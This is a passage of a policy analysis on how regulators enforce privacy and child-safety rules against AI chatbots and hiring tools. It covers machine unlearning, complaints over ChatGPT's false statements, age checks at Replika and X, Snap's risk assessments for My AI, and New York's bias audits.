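An objection takes effect when the company trains its next model, if it can find the person's data. This is difficult because a person's name may appear on hundreds of web pages, in copies of those pages and in articles that spell it differently, and other people may share the name. Removing only the pages that the person lists would miss the rest, while removing every page with the name would delete text about strangers. Removal will usually be incomplete, and an outsider can hardly tell how much data remains.

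Further training can work sooner. The company writes examples of correct answers, for instance that Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, exposed a bribery scandal and did not go to prison for it. It then adjusts the weights until the model gives such answers. This is a technical fix by the two-copies test. But the model may learn the right answer to questions that resemble the examples and still make the old mistake when someone asks differently, for example by requesting a list of politicians with convictions.

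An output filter is the most reliable way to stop a particular string of text, and the names that made ChatGPT fail in 2024 fit OpenAI's description of its fallback. But a filter on a name also blocks true statements about the person. Hood presumably wanted people to know that he had exposed the scandal, and a block on his name hides that too. A name filter also doesn't help if the answer describes someone as "the former mayor of" a town without naming them.

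The only sure way to remove a person's data from a model is to train a new model without it. No company would do this for a single request, but companies regularly replace their models and can carry out accumulated objections when they do. Canada provides an example on a larger scale. Four Canadian privacy regulators reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had retired the ChatGPT models whose training broke Canadian law, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. They also found that safeguards in the current models limited the use of personal information and made corrections easier.

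Whether a form leads to any of these changes depends on the company, and the person who sent it receives no evidence that the company has made them.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning methods aim to remove chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If they worked well, developers could apply a request made through an erasure form to the current model, not only to later ones.

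The ideal is easy to define. Call the training data D, the data to forget x, and the training procedure A. Perfect unlearning would turn the existing model into one that could equally have come from training on D without x. Since training involves some randomness, the comparison is again between probabilities. For an unlearning procedure U, every set S of possible models should satisfy

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U produces a model in S] / Pr[A, trained without x, produces a model in S] ≤ e^ε.

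If ε is zero, the two probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact. The larger ε is, the more influence of x may remain. This definition is similar to the two-copies test but stricter, because it compares the models themselves and not only their answers.

One way to achieve exact unlearning is to prepare for it. A company could divide its training data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To forget a page in one part, it would retrain one model out of 20, for about 5% of the original work. But requests add up. If r requests fall at random among k parts, the share of models that need retraining is on average

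1 − (1 − 1/k)^r.

With 20 parts and 50 requests, this comes to 92%, which saves little. A person who appears on many pages may also appear in every part. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, so it is weaker than a single model trained on all of it.

Developers of large language models mostly use approximate methods instead. Ordinary training measures how badly the model predicts a text, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The simplest kind of unlearning does the reverse for the text to be forgotten while continuing to train on other text, to protect the model's general ability:

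new weights = old weights + η∇L(forget) − λη∇L(keep).

Here L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, η is the size of each step, and λ is the importance given to the text the model should keep. Other methods train the model to say that it doesn't know, or disturb its internal signals when a particular subject comes up.

Nobody can prove a small ε for a large language model treated in this way, so researchers test such methods by trying to recover the information, and they often succeed. A model that seems to have lost the information may still produce it when the question is reworded or asked in another language. Storing the weights with less numerical precision, which companies routinely do to save money, can also undo some of the unlearning. A short period of further training can do the same, in some cases even on text unrelated to the subject.

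Researchers have tested whether unlearning removes information from a model by making it unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retraining it on some of them and then asking about the others. The retraining examples give no clue to the other facts, so a model that had lost them could not answer. In these experiments, models have recovered much of what they seemed to have lost, which means the information was still in the weights and unlearning had mainly suppressed it.

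Whether suppression is enough depends on what access people have to the model. Most people use ChatGPT through a chat window and can't retrain it or change its numerical precision, so suppression may be enough for them, at least against casual questions. When a company publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek does, anyone with modest skills can try to recover what was suppressed. A regulator that accepts unlearning as erasure would need to know which kind of access applies, and asking the chatbot a few direct questions would not distinguish suppression from removal.

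Unlearning may also fail to correct false statements, because it removes something the model learned from its data, and a hallucination may have no source there. No web page claimed that Hood had gone to prison for the bribery. The model apparently combined his name with a real bribery case to produce a false statement. Making it forget the pages about him might even lead to more errors, since it would have less information and guess more, unless the company also trained it to decline to answer.

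### The complaints from noyb

In April 2024 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Kalai and Vempala expect models to invent facts like birthdays. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about the person.

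In the same month, OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors by further training where possible and otherwise used filters. The two accounts are compatible if correction was not possible in this case, but the complainant's experience was worse than the general description suggests, because filtering out a public figure's wrong birthday means removing that person from the service's answers.

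In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a much more serious error. ChatGPT had told a man who asked about himself that he had murdered two of his children. It mixed this false claim with correct details about his family and home town, which would make it easier for a stranger to believe. Blocking his name would stop the accusation from appearing, but noyb argues that the GDPR's duty of accuracy applies to the data the company still holds, including what is in the model.

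These complaints have not yet led to a ruling on that argument. In March 2026, Cross-Border Data Forum counted no decision on ChatGPT from any European regulator other than the Garante. OpenAI's Irish establishment, because of which the Garante lost its fine, also affects complaints about false statements, since the DPC now leads on cross-border cases against the company. The DPC has held the Garante's file on accuracy since the November 2024 decision.

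The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* reports that Canada's regulators found OpenAI had given too little notice of possible errors and, until recently, had not assessed the accuracy of the personal information in ChatGPT's answers. They also found that it had not given everyone an easily accessible and effective way to correct or delete their data. The regulators made these findings three years after OpenAI set up a form for Europeans, and they considered whether the mechanism for correcting or deleting data was effective as well as whether it existed.

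The Canadian remedies concern both documents and model outputs. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI had six months, until about early November 2026, to better explain how users can challenge the accuracy of answers. OpenAI also had to test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives. A regulator could repeat this test without the company's help.

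### Forms that come before training

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's objection form after it had trained the models behind the service. In Ireland, by contrast, the DPC persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause its plan to train language models on what adults in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. During the pause, which lasted almost a year, Meta revised its plan and the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the EDPB adopted in December 2024.

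According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta's revised plan included clearer notices, a better objection form, the removal of identifying details from the data and filters on the model's output. Meta began training in May 2025. The plan was better than a form alone, and the form also came at a better time, because a company that receives an objection before training can leave out the person's posts instead of having to make the model unlearn them. Meta also knows which account each post belongs to, so it doesn't have to match names to web pages.

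Even then, the form can't easily cover what other people have written about the person who objects, or a photograph that a friend has posted. Everyone who does nothing also remains in the training data, whether they agree, haven't seen the notice or haven't got round to objecting. Such a form therefore has little effect on the model as a whole unless a large share of users object.

LinkedIn's plan shows how a regulator can deal with part of this problem. The company told the DPC in March 2025 that it would start training its own models on European members' data in November. After discussions with the DPC, it improved its notices on the right to opt out. It also narrowed the range and time period of the data it would use, strengthened the measures that keep out data from members under 18, and added filters against sensitive material such as trade union content. The changes to the data protect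 people who never open the form, and should also alter the resulting model.

The DPC wrote that it "has not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of the data, but that the measures had addressed its concerns well enough that it saw no need to intervene further for now. This leaves the DPC free to act later, but LinkedIn members have no ruling on whether the training is lawful, much as Italians have none on ChatGPT.

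In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. This served people who did not want X to use their posts better than any form would have, because they did not have to do anything. The settlement held, but in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of European users' data for AI training.

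The DPC also required LinkedIn to submit a report within five months of the start of training, including LinkedIn's own updated evaluation of how well the safeguards work.

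## Age prompts and age checks

An age prompt stops only the children who give their real age. The Garante accepted such a prompt from OpenAI when ChatGPT returned to Italy in 2023. The same year, it accepted a similar one from Replika, another chatbot it had blocked, and it later tested whether Replika's age check worked.

### The block on Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka, a San Francisco company. Users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor and talk to it by text or voice. Luka offered it only to adults.

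On 2 February 2023, after press reports and preliminary checks, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the final decision in the case, Replika asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but not their age. It had no way to block users who said they were minors, and it gave answers clearly unsuitable for them.

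Luka cut off its Italian users and asked the Garante to lift the block. By the end of March it had added an age gate, a page that asks for a date of birth and turns away anyone under 18. It had also stopped offering sexual conversations to people who joined after 1 February. In June, after a hearing, Luka offered to end sexual conversations for everyone in Italy and to keep romantic ones in a paid version, where the user's payment card would serve as a further age check.

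On 22 June the Garante suspended the block on six conditions. Luka replied on 14 July that it had met all of them.

| Condition of June 2023 | Luka's reply of July 2023 | What the Garante found by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated privacy notice before sign-up | Notice ready | Better, but only in English and without storage periods |
| Age gate on every registration page | Age gate ready | In place, with gaps |
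| Waiting period for minors who have been turned away | 24 hours | Did not always apply |
| Simple way to object, or to see, correct or delete data | Ready | No defect reported |
| Plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with language analysis | Software asks users who identify as minors to confirm their age | Reacted only to unambiguous statements |
| Plan for letting users flag inappropriate answers | Flagging ready | In place, effect unknown |

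Luka wrote that these measures would apply once the service reopened, so nobody in Italy could yet use the features its letter described. Luka enclosed its new privacy notice, but the decision mentions no other evidence with the letter, so the Garante had to rely on Luka's description of the rest.

The conditions were also weakest on the hardest part of the problem. The Garante required an age gate, but only a plan for a stronger check. Ending sexual conversations, a technical fix by the two-copies test, would have changed what a child could read on Replika more than any of the six conditions. Luka had offered to do this eight days before the order, but the Garante did not include it in the order.

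### What the Garante found when it went back

The Garante sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. In its decision of 10 April 2025, the Garante found that, on the day of the block, Luka had not identified its legal grounds for using people's data, had informed users poorly and had no age check. The published text omits the amount of the fine, which was €5 million according to the Garante's press release *AI* of 19 May 2025.

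Data protection law has no general rule that a chatbot must check ages. The Garante reasoned that a service meant only for adults does not need children's data, so by letting children in, Luka collected more data than it needed. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that its mobile app had kept out minors even before the block, but the Garante found no age check then, either at registration or during use.

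The decision also reports technical checks of the service as it stood in April 2025, nearly 21 months after Luka's letter. The checks covered the privacy notice, registration process, user profile, waiting period, language analysis and flagging function. The decision does not date the individual checks or give the number of test accounts.

Users could later change the age they had declared, and the waiting period had a gap. The language analysis responded only when users stated outright that they were under 18, and the software then just asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

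Luka had built the features its letter listed, which were an age gate, a waiting period, some language analysis and a flagging button, but the Garante had to use the service to learn how well they worked. Even by using it, the Garante could not determine what effect reports made with the flagging button had. It would have needed Luka's internal records, or a comparison of the chatbot's answers before and after a large number of reports.

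The technical findings do not cover the chatbot's answers. One of the original complaints was that Replika gave minors unsuitable answers, and Luka had offered to remove the sexual ones in Italy. A tester could have checked the answers with the same accounts used to test the age gate.

The breaches the Garante declared all date from 2 February 2023. For the gaps it found in 2025, it ordered Luka to repair the age check within 30 days and to report within 60 days on what it had done. The Garante's own tests had shown that a company's report was a poor guide to whether the check worked, yet it asked for another report. It can fine Luka for not sending one, and it can test the service again.

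Luka has challenged the decision in court. According to a note the Garante added to the published text, the case is pending, so the Garante is not applying the extra penalty of publishing the order. Unlike the OpenAI decision, the Replika decision is still on the Garante's website.

Luka will probably find it harder to use the argument that OpenAI won with. Luka told the Garante that it had staff in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority responsible. However, it never named a Dutch company or sent any document showing that one existed, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

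### How the methods work and how often they fail

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* distinguishes between verification, which matches users with documents; estimation, which uses physical features such as the face; and inference, which uses existing information about the user. A declared date of birth fits none of these groups because it relies only on the user's word.

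The Australian trial is the largest official test of age checks so far, covering more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. The government published the results in 2025, before its ban on social media for under-16s took effect. In the UK, Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, assessed the main age-check methods in October 2026 for a similar ban due to start in March 2027.

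With a **declared date of birth**, the user types in a date and the software compares it with the minimum age. The software makes no errors of its own, so the failure rate is the share of minors who enter a false date. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom judged this method ineffective, along with contract terms and parental consent.

**Age inferred from behaviour.** A company looks for signs of age in what it already knows about an account, such as how old the account is or what its owner writes about. Replika's language analysis was a crude version. The method requires no effort from the user, but it is of little use at sign-up, when the company knows almost nothing about the person. Ofcom allows platforms to infer some adults' ages from their past activity. The Australian and British results include no general error rate for the method, and one would be hard to define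 because accuracy depends on how much information each company holds.

**Facial estimation.** The user takes a selfie, and a model that has learned from many faces of known age estimates theirs from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The service compares the estimate with a pass mark, and the provider then normally deletes the image. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error,

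MAE = (|e₁ − a₁| + |e₂ − a₂| + … + |eₙ − aₙ|) / n,

where e is a person's estimated age, a is the true age, and n is the number of people tested. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), the part of the Australian trial that covers this method, used more than 27,000 facial image tests in controlled settings. The best systems had an MAE of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Ofcom puts the margin of error at a few years and suggests that platforms add a second method.

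An error of this size matters little for a 35-year-old but a great deal for a 17-year-old. Services therefore often set the pass mark above the legal age and send anyone who falls short to another check. With a pass mark of 19 for an age limit of 18, most systems in the trial recognised at least 92% of adults. This figure doesn't count the minors let in by mistake, the error that matters most to a child safety regulator.

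**Identity documents.** The service compares a passport or driving licence with a live image of the user, or asks a bank or digital identity company that has already checked the person's age. This relies on a recorded date of birth instead of an estimate, but the face comparison can fail and the document may belong to someone else. The more common problem is that people don't have the document. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of British 16 and 17-year-olds have photo ID and about 90% have a bank account. Stanciuc adds that Ofcom left credit card, mobile network and email checks off its list because they can prove only that someone is 18, not 16.

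The Australian results are open to dispute. The organisers tested mostly mature products, and accuracy varied in poor conditions. Some systems were less accurate for older adults, non-white people, and women and girls close to the age limit. Indigenous Australians were under-represented in the systems' training data. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* also noted problems with checks for age 13, and described verification as somewhat more established than estimation.

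Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, is the trial's sharpest critic. Its chair, John Pane, sat on the trial's advisory board until he resigned in August 2025. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released*, the group objects that the organisers' earlier claims favoured the technology and that the organisers' own evidence contradicted some of those claims. The government's summary, that the trial found age assurance "effective", is less precise than the organisers' explanation that no facial estimation system can enforce an exact age limit without either accepting some errors or wrongly stopping some people who are old enough.

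### Ten thousand sign-ups

Suppose 10,000 people sign up for a chatbot meant for adults, and 1,000 of them are minors, 200 at each age from 13 to 17.

If the service asks only for a date of birth, the number of minors who get in depends on how many lie. If 70% lie, 700 out of 1,000 get in. The service turns away no adults.

For facial estimation, the trial's average error can be turned into a rough estimate of how many minors would pass. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. An MAE of 1.4 years then corresponds to a standard deviation σ of about 1.75 years, and the chance that a person of age a passes a mark m is

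1 − Φ((m − a) / σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a pass mark of 19, someone aged 17 and a half has a chance of about 20%, and someone aged 14 and a half has a chance of about 0.5%. Adding up the five age groups gives about 60 minors who pass. A pass mark of 18 would let in about 140, and a pass mark of 21 only about 6.

These numbers are probably optimistic, since they use the best systems' error in controlled conditions, assume an idealised curve and leave out deliberate deception. But they show that most of the errors would involve 16 and 17-year-olds, whereas a 13-year-old can get past a check based on a declared date of birth as easily as a 17-year-old can.

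A higher pass mark wrongly stops more adults. If the system recognises 92% of adults at a mark of 19, it wrongly stops 720 of the 9,000, mostly people in their late teens and early twenties. The service would then ask them for an identity document, along with the 940 minors it correctly stopped. Ofcom estimates that 6% of 16 and 17-year-olds have no photo ID. If the same is true of the 720 adults, 43 of them lose access.

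| Check | Minors who get in | Adults who must show ID | Adults who lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared date of birth, if 70% of minors lie | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Face, pass mark 19, then ID | About 60 | 720 | 43 |
| ID for everyone | 0 if the check never fails | 9,000 | 540 |

The table shows why a company might prefer asking for a birth date even if it wants to keep children out, and why a data protection authority might hesitate to demand a stricter check. The strictest check requires 9,000 adults to give an identity document to a companion chatbot, and many of them will also confide private matters to it. Data protection law requires companies to collect no more data than they need, and the Garante applied this same rule to Luka for letting in children. In 2023 the Garante had to weigh keeping children out against limiting data collection, without a common European standard for age checks.

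This doesn't mean the Garante had to settle for a birth date. Facial estimation followed by ID would have cut the number of minors in this example by more than 90% while asking fewer than one adult in ten for a document. The Garante had also told Luka that the lack of a common standard did not excuse the company from checking ages. Even asking for a birth date keeps out the 300 minors in the example who answer honestly, with almost no burden on anyone.

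### Changing who gets in and changing the answers

The 60 minors who pass the facial check in the example get the same answers as the adults, unless the service also has a restricted mode for users it takes for minors. With such a mode, an adult mistaken for a minor can still use the service in restricted form, but any minor the system misses still gets the adult version.

OpenAI chose this approach after parents sued it over a teenager's death. In January 2026 it began to roll out age prediction in ChatGPT, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signs such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used and the owner's stated age. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get a version that restricts graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual or romantic role play. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie through Persona,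 whose facial estimation was among those in the Australian trial.

Here too, the error rate determines which users are worse off. Suppose, hypothetically, that age prediction correctly identifies 80% of minors and mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Of the same 10,000 users, 800 minors would get the teenage version and 200 would get the adult one. The teenage version would also go to 450 adults, who would make up more than a third of its users. A company has a commercial reason to reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence before it restricts an account, but doing so would leave more minors with the adult version. A regulator would need both rates to judge the system, and usually only the company can calculate them, because outsiders don't know the users' real ages.

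Outsiders can still test the teenage version. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, also after a lawsuit. The American campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested the service in 2025 using accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation, their adult testers recorded 669 interactions that they judged harmful, about one every five minutes. The groups chose the conversations and defined harm themselves, so the figure is not an estimate of what an average teenager would see. But it is good evidence that the restrictions often failed, and the groups gathered it without access to the company's systems.

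In late 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s and introduced age assurance that combined a model that infers age with outside checks. This removed the problem of unsuitable answers for teenagers the company recognises as under 18. It also made the age check far more important, because there is no longer a restricted version between a teenager who passes as an adult and the adult characters.

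### Ofcom's finding on X

Ofcom tests services more systematically. British law requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from it. This standard is based on results, so a company can't meet it merely by having an age gate. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) describes a pilot test of one age assurance method, planned for spring 2026, with further tests to follow. Ofcom's researchers may sign up to a site under fictional identities and go through the whole process as a user would. Ofcom planned to do this only where it already suspected that a method was failing, and to use the results to decide whether to act.

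Ofcom also used its own accounts in its investigation of the social network X, which it opened on 12 January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February, in which its researchers would use the service through accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports a gap in X's age checks. Accounts not verified as belonging to adults could still access some pornographic material behind X's age gates, though only under specific conditions. The gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not said whether it found the gap through its own accounts or through information it demanded from X.

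When Ofcom raised the problem, X immediately changed its systems so that accounts without a completed age check could no longer reach the material. X already had age gates and designated methods of proving age, and the change went beyond a procedural fix by making the restriction apply consistently. A tester can check this with an unverified account, so Ofcom doesn't have to take X's word for it. Ofcom has not published a test of the repaired system, but it continues to monitor X's age checks, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

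In return, X received an outcome close to a commitment decision. Ofcom set aside its assessment of whether X had met its duties to protect children, to concentrate on illegal content, and made no finding on those duties. It may return to them if new information appears. X therefore avoids, at least for now, a ruling that could have led to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The lack of a finding also leaves other companies unsure how large a gap in an age check can be before it breaks the law.

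The Garante and Ofcom handled gaps in a working age check in opposite ways. The Garante declared Replika's check deficient, published the defects and ordered a repair, and its decision is now before a court. Ofcom got X to repair its check and left the legal question undecided. Ofcom's approach probably worked better for children on X, since the change was immediate, while Replika's Italian users waited nearly two years for the Garante to publish the defects in Replika's check.

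Ofcom also planned tests for summer 2026 in which its researchers would use APIs to send search engines and generative AI models queries that might produce content harmful to children. Such a test can show what a model will produce, but usually not whether a chatbot's teenage mode works, because the company applies that mode in its consumer app, where it has an account and an estimate of the user's age. Ofcom planned separate research in summer and autumn on the content that child accounts can see on X.

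## Risk assessments written by the company itself

Some laws require a company to assess the risks of its own system in writing, so a regulator can enforce these laws largely by reading the assessment. Under the GDPR and its near-identical British version, a company must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The DPIA sets out what could go wrong for those people and what the company will do about it.

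In 2023 and 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reviewed five versions of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for My AI, a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. The ICO provisionally judged the first four inadequate and accepted the fifth.

### Five assessments of one chatbot

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February and opened it to all British users on 19 April. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's models, with Snap's own instructions on how to answer. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users were aged 13 to 17 while only subscribers had it.

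Snap dated its first DPIA 24 February, three days before the launch. When the ICO asked for it that spring, Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and offered to answer a list of general questions instead. The ICO then used its legal power to demand the DPIA, and by early June had full copies of four versions.

On 6 October the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that a company can contest before the regulator makes its decision. In the ICO's announcement, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, described "a worrying failure" to assess the privacy risks to children and other users. The ICO threatened to stop Snap using British users' data for My AI until Snap had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. This would have taken My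 AI offline in the UK, and an adequate DPIA would have been enough to restore it.

Snap sent the fifth version of its DPIA on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. *Snap My AI ICO decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the hearing somewhat unusual. On 21 May 2024 the ICO accepted the fifth version and closed the case.

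| | First four versions, February to May 2023 | Fifth version, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Unclear on advertising and on how long Snap kept data | Each step from question to answer, what goes to OpenAI and Microsoft, and storage periods |
| Number of users | Not stated | Daily and monthly averages, including for the UK |
| Risk ratings | Single words, such as "probable" and "high" | A reason for each rating, and the alternatives Snap rejected |
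| Users aged 13 to 17 | Higher risk noted, but no extra measures in the first two versions | Separate analysis under the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code, with specific measures |

Snap's reasons make its ratings easier to challenge. Snap called it "probable" that teenagers would see unsuitable content without safeguards, rated the harm "significant", and set the overall risk at "high". It also rated the sharing of sensitive information, such as details of a user's health, "probable" and "significant", but set the overall risk at "medium". Snap may have had a good reason for the lower rating, since "probable" in the second case described the sharing and not the harm. The ICO reports both results without commenting on the difference.

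Snap also listed its measures for teenagers. It uses the lower of each user's declared age and the age Snap has inferred to assign an age range, which it sends to OpenAI so that My AI answers suitably on topics such as alcohol. My AI refuses to write essays, teenagers see a notice advising them to ask an adult if they are unsure about an answer, and parents can see whether their child is using the chatbot.

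The age instruction and the refusal to write essays are technical fixes by the two-copies test. But Snap had told the ICO in July 2023, three months before the preliminary notice, that it already shared whether a user's stated age was between 13 and 17. So the fifth DPIA partly described an existing safeguard that the earlier versions had omitted.

The changes that clearly followed the notice were to the interface. Snap reworded the text people see when they first open My AI, and by February 2024 it had given parents a switch to turn the chatbot off. When parents use the switch, it protects their child more than any change to the chatbot's answers would.

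### A high risk recorded by mistake

All four early versions of Snap's risk assessment rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" even with its safeguards, and marked that risk as accepted. A company that reaches this conclusion must consult the ICO before it starts using the data. Snap did not, and in October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that this also broke the law.

Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that, in meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023, Snap had judged the remaining risk to children to be medium. Someone had recorded it wrongly in the first DPIA, and Snap copied the error into the next three without noticing.

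The ICO pointed out that Snap's explanation was inconsistent in places, and that Snap called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous" although an important error had survived four versions. It still accepted the explanation, and so found no breach of the duty to consult.

A signed statement carries more weight than a lawyer's letter, because the person who signs it is responsible for its accuracy. It is still the company's own account of what people concluded in private meetings, and the ICO cites no minutes or messages from those meetings.

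The explanation also raises doubts about DPIAs in general. Either the "high" rating was right and Snap launched a product for teenagers without a consultation that the law required, or it was wrong and four successive DPIAs misstated the company's own view on the most important question, which would have misled a regulator reading them.

### What the ICO left unexamined

The ICO wrote that it "has not assessed, and makes no findings in respect of, the wider processing" of data for My AI, and that it "has not assessed the legality of Snap's reliance on the lawful bases" for using people's data. It also made no finding on whether Snap keeps data for too long, although it praised Snap's fuller explanation of storage periods.

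Snap had concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious about what they told My AI than about what they typed into other online services. The ICO took no view on whether this was reasonable, but counted it in Snap's favour as evidence that the company had considered the question. Yet the ICO had already seen Snap's log of problem answers from April to June 2023, and cited it as evidence that the chatbot was handling information on users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

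The ICO's published decision, which has some figures and details redacted, does not describe the ICO testing the chatbot's answers. The ICO relied on the DPIAs, Snap's letters and internal documents, the hearing and the witness statement.

The legal standard partly explains why regulators accept these assessments. In a 2019 case about police use of facial recognition, the High Court held that a data protection impact assessment requires reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry. It fails if the company's approach was clearly lacking or rested on something demonstrably false. Under this standard, a company that considered the risks properly can pass even if the regulator would have reached a different conclusion.

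But the same standard allows testing. If a company writes that its chatbot gives 14-year-olds suitable answers about alcohol, and it doesn't, the DPIA rests on a false claim. The ICO could have opened two accounts, one for a 14-year-old and one for an adult, and compared the chatbot's answers to the same questions. This would have shown whether the main safeguard for teenagers worked, though not what Snap's managers believed in February 2023.

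The ICO's public statement gave a stronger impression than its decision. *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) said that Snap had shown it "had implemented appropriate mitigations". The decision described them only as measures that Snap expected to address the risks. A parent who read only the announcement could easily conclude that the regulator had checked the safeguards. The ICO also promised to keep monitoring My AI.

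### The case for writing risks down

The argument for DPIAs is that a company will find problems it would otherwise miss if it has to describe its system, list the ways it could hurt people and name a remedy for each. The ICO's 2023 announcement calls this a way to "systematically analyse, identify and minimise" risks, "when done properly".

The Snap case offers some support. In the first three versions of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), Snap counted a warning against sharing confidential or sensitive information as a safeguard. Users saw the warning when they first opened My AI. In about May 2023 Snap moved it to a support page and never explained why. Because Snap had written the safeguard down, the ICO could compare the DPIA with the app and notice that the warning was missing. In December Snap changed the opening notice so that the app and the DPIA matched again.

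The "high" rating also helped, whether or not it was a mistake, because it gave the ICO a reason to ask about children. Snap then had to explain its safeguards for them in detail. The law firm Pinsent Masons credits the exchanges between Snap and the ICO with producing a "significantly improved DPIA".

However, Snap made that improvement only because a regulator threatened it. Snap wrote four versions in about three months without finding its own error, and it did not hand over its DPIA until the ICO used its legal powers. If nobody outside the company had read the DPIA, it would presumably have stayed as it was. Companies seem to improve these documents when they have to defend them to a reader who can stop the product, and regulators can read very few DPIAs that closely.

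### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than a DPIA because it requires an independent auditor and numerical results. It covers automated employment decision tools, programs that score or sort job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if the auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

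The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If the tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination that calls for a closer look.

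Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply. The city does not approve the auditors.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A tool falls under it if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a program's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and two interviews 30% each needs an audit. Another company that uses the same program but gives the score 30% and the interviews 35% each doesn't, even though the program may be equally biased at both companies.

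In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reports that the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study doesn't conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no public report might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

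Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to hold back low ratios, which could help someone sue them for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. At least one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

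*Auditing Work* (2024) reports similar evidence from interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it, and some said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below four-fifths. The second claim is hard to compare with the nine ratios out of 386, because each report contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough for a tool to fall short. Both claims also come from people who sell audits. Still, they make it unlikely that the published reports are a fair sample.

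An auditor can also get a flattering result without miscalculating anything. One interviewee said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that made a tool look excellent. Some clients had no data on applicants' sex or race. One client assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, although the city forbids guessed data of this kind.

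Even complete and accurate data can mislead when an auditor adds up different jobs. The DCWP lets companies pool their data for an audit, even if they hire for different kinds of position. Here is a hypothetical tool that companies use for two kinds of job:

| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 30 of 100 | 4 of 20 | 0.67 |
| Office | 14 of 20 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
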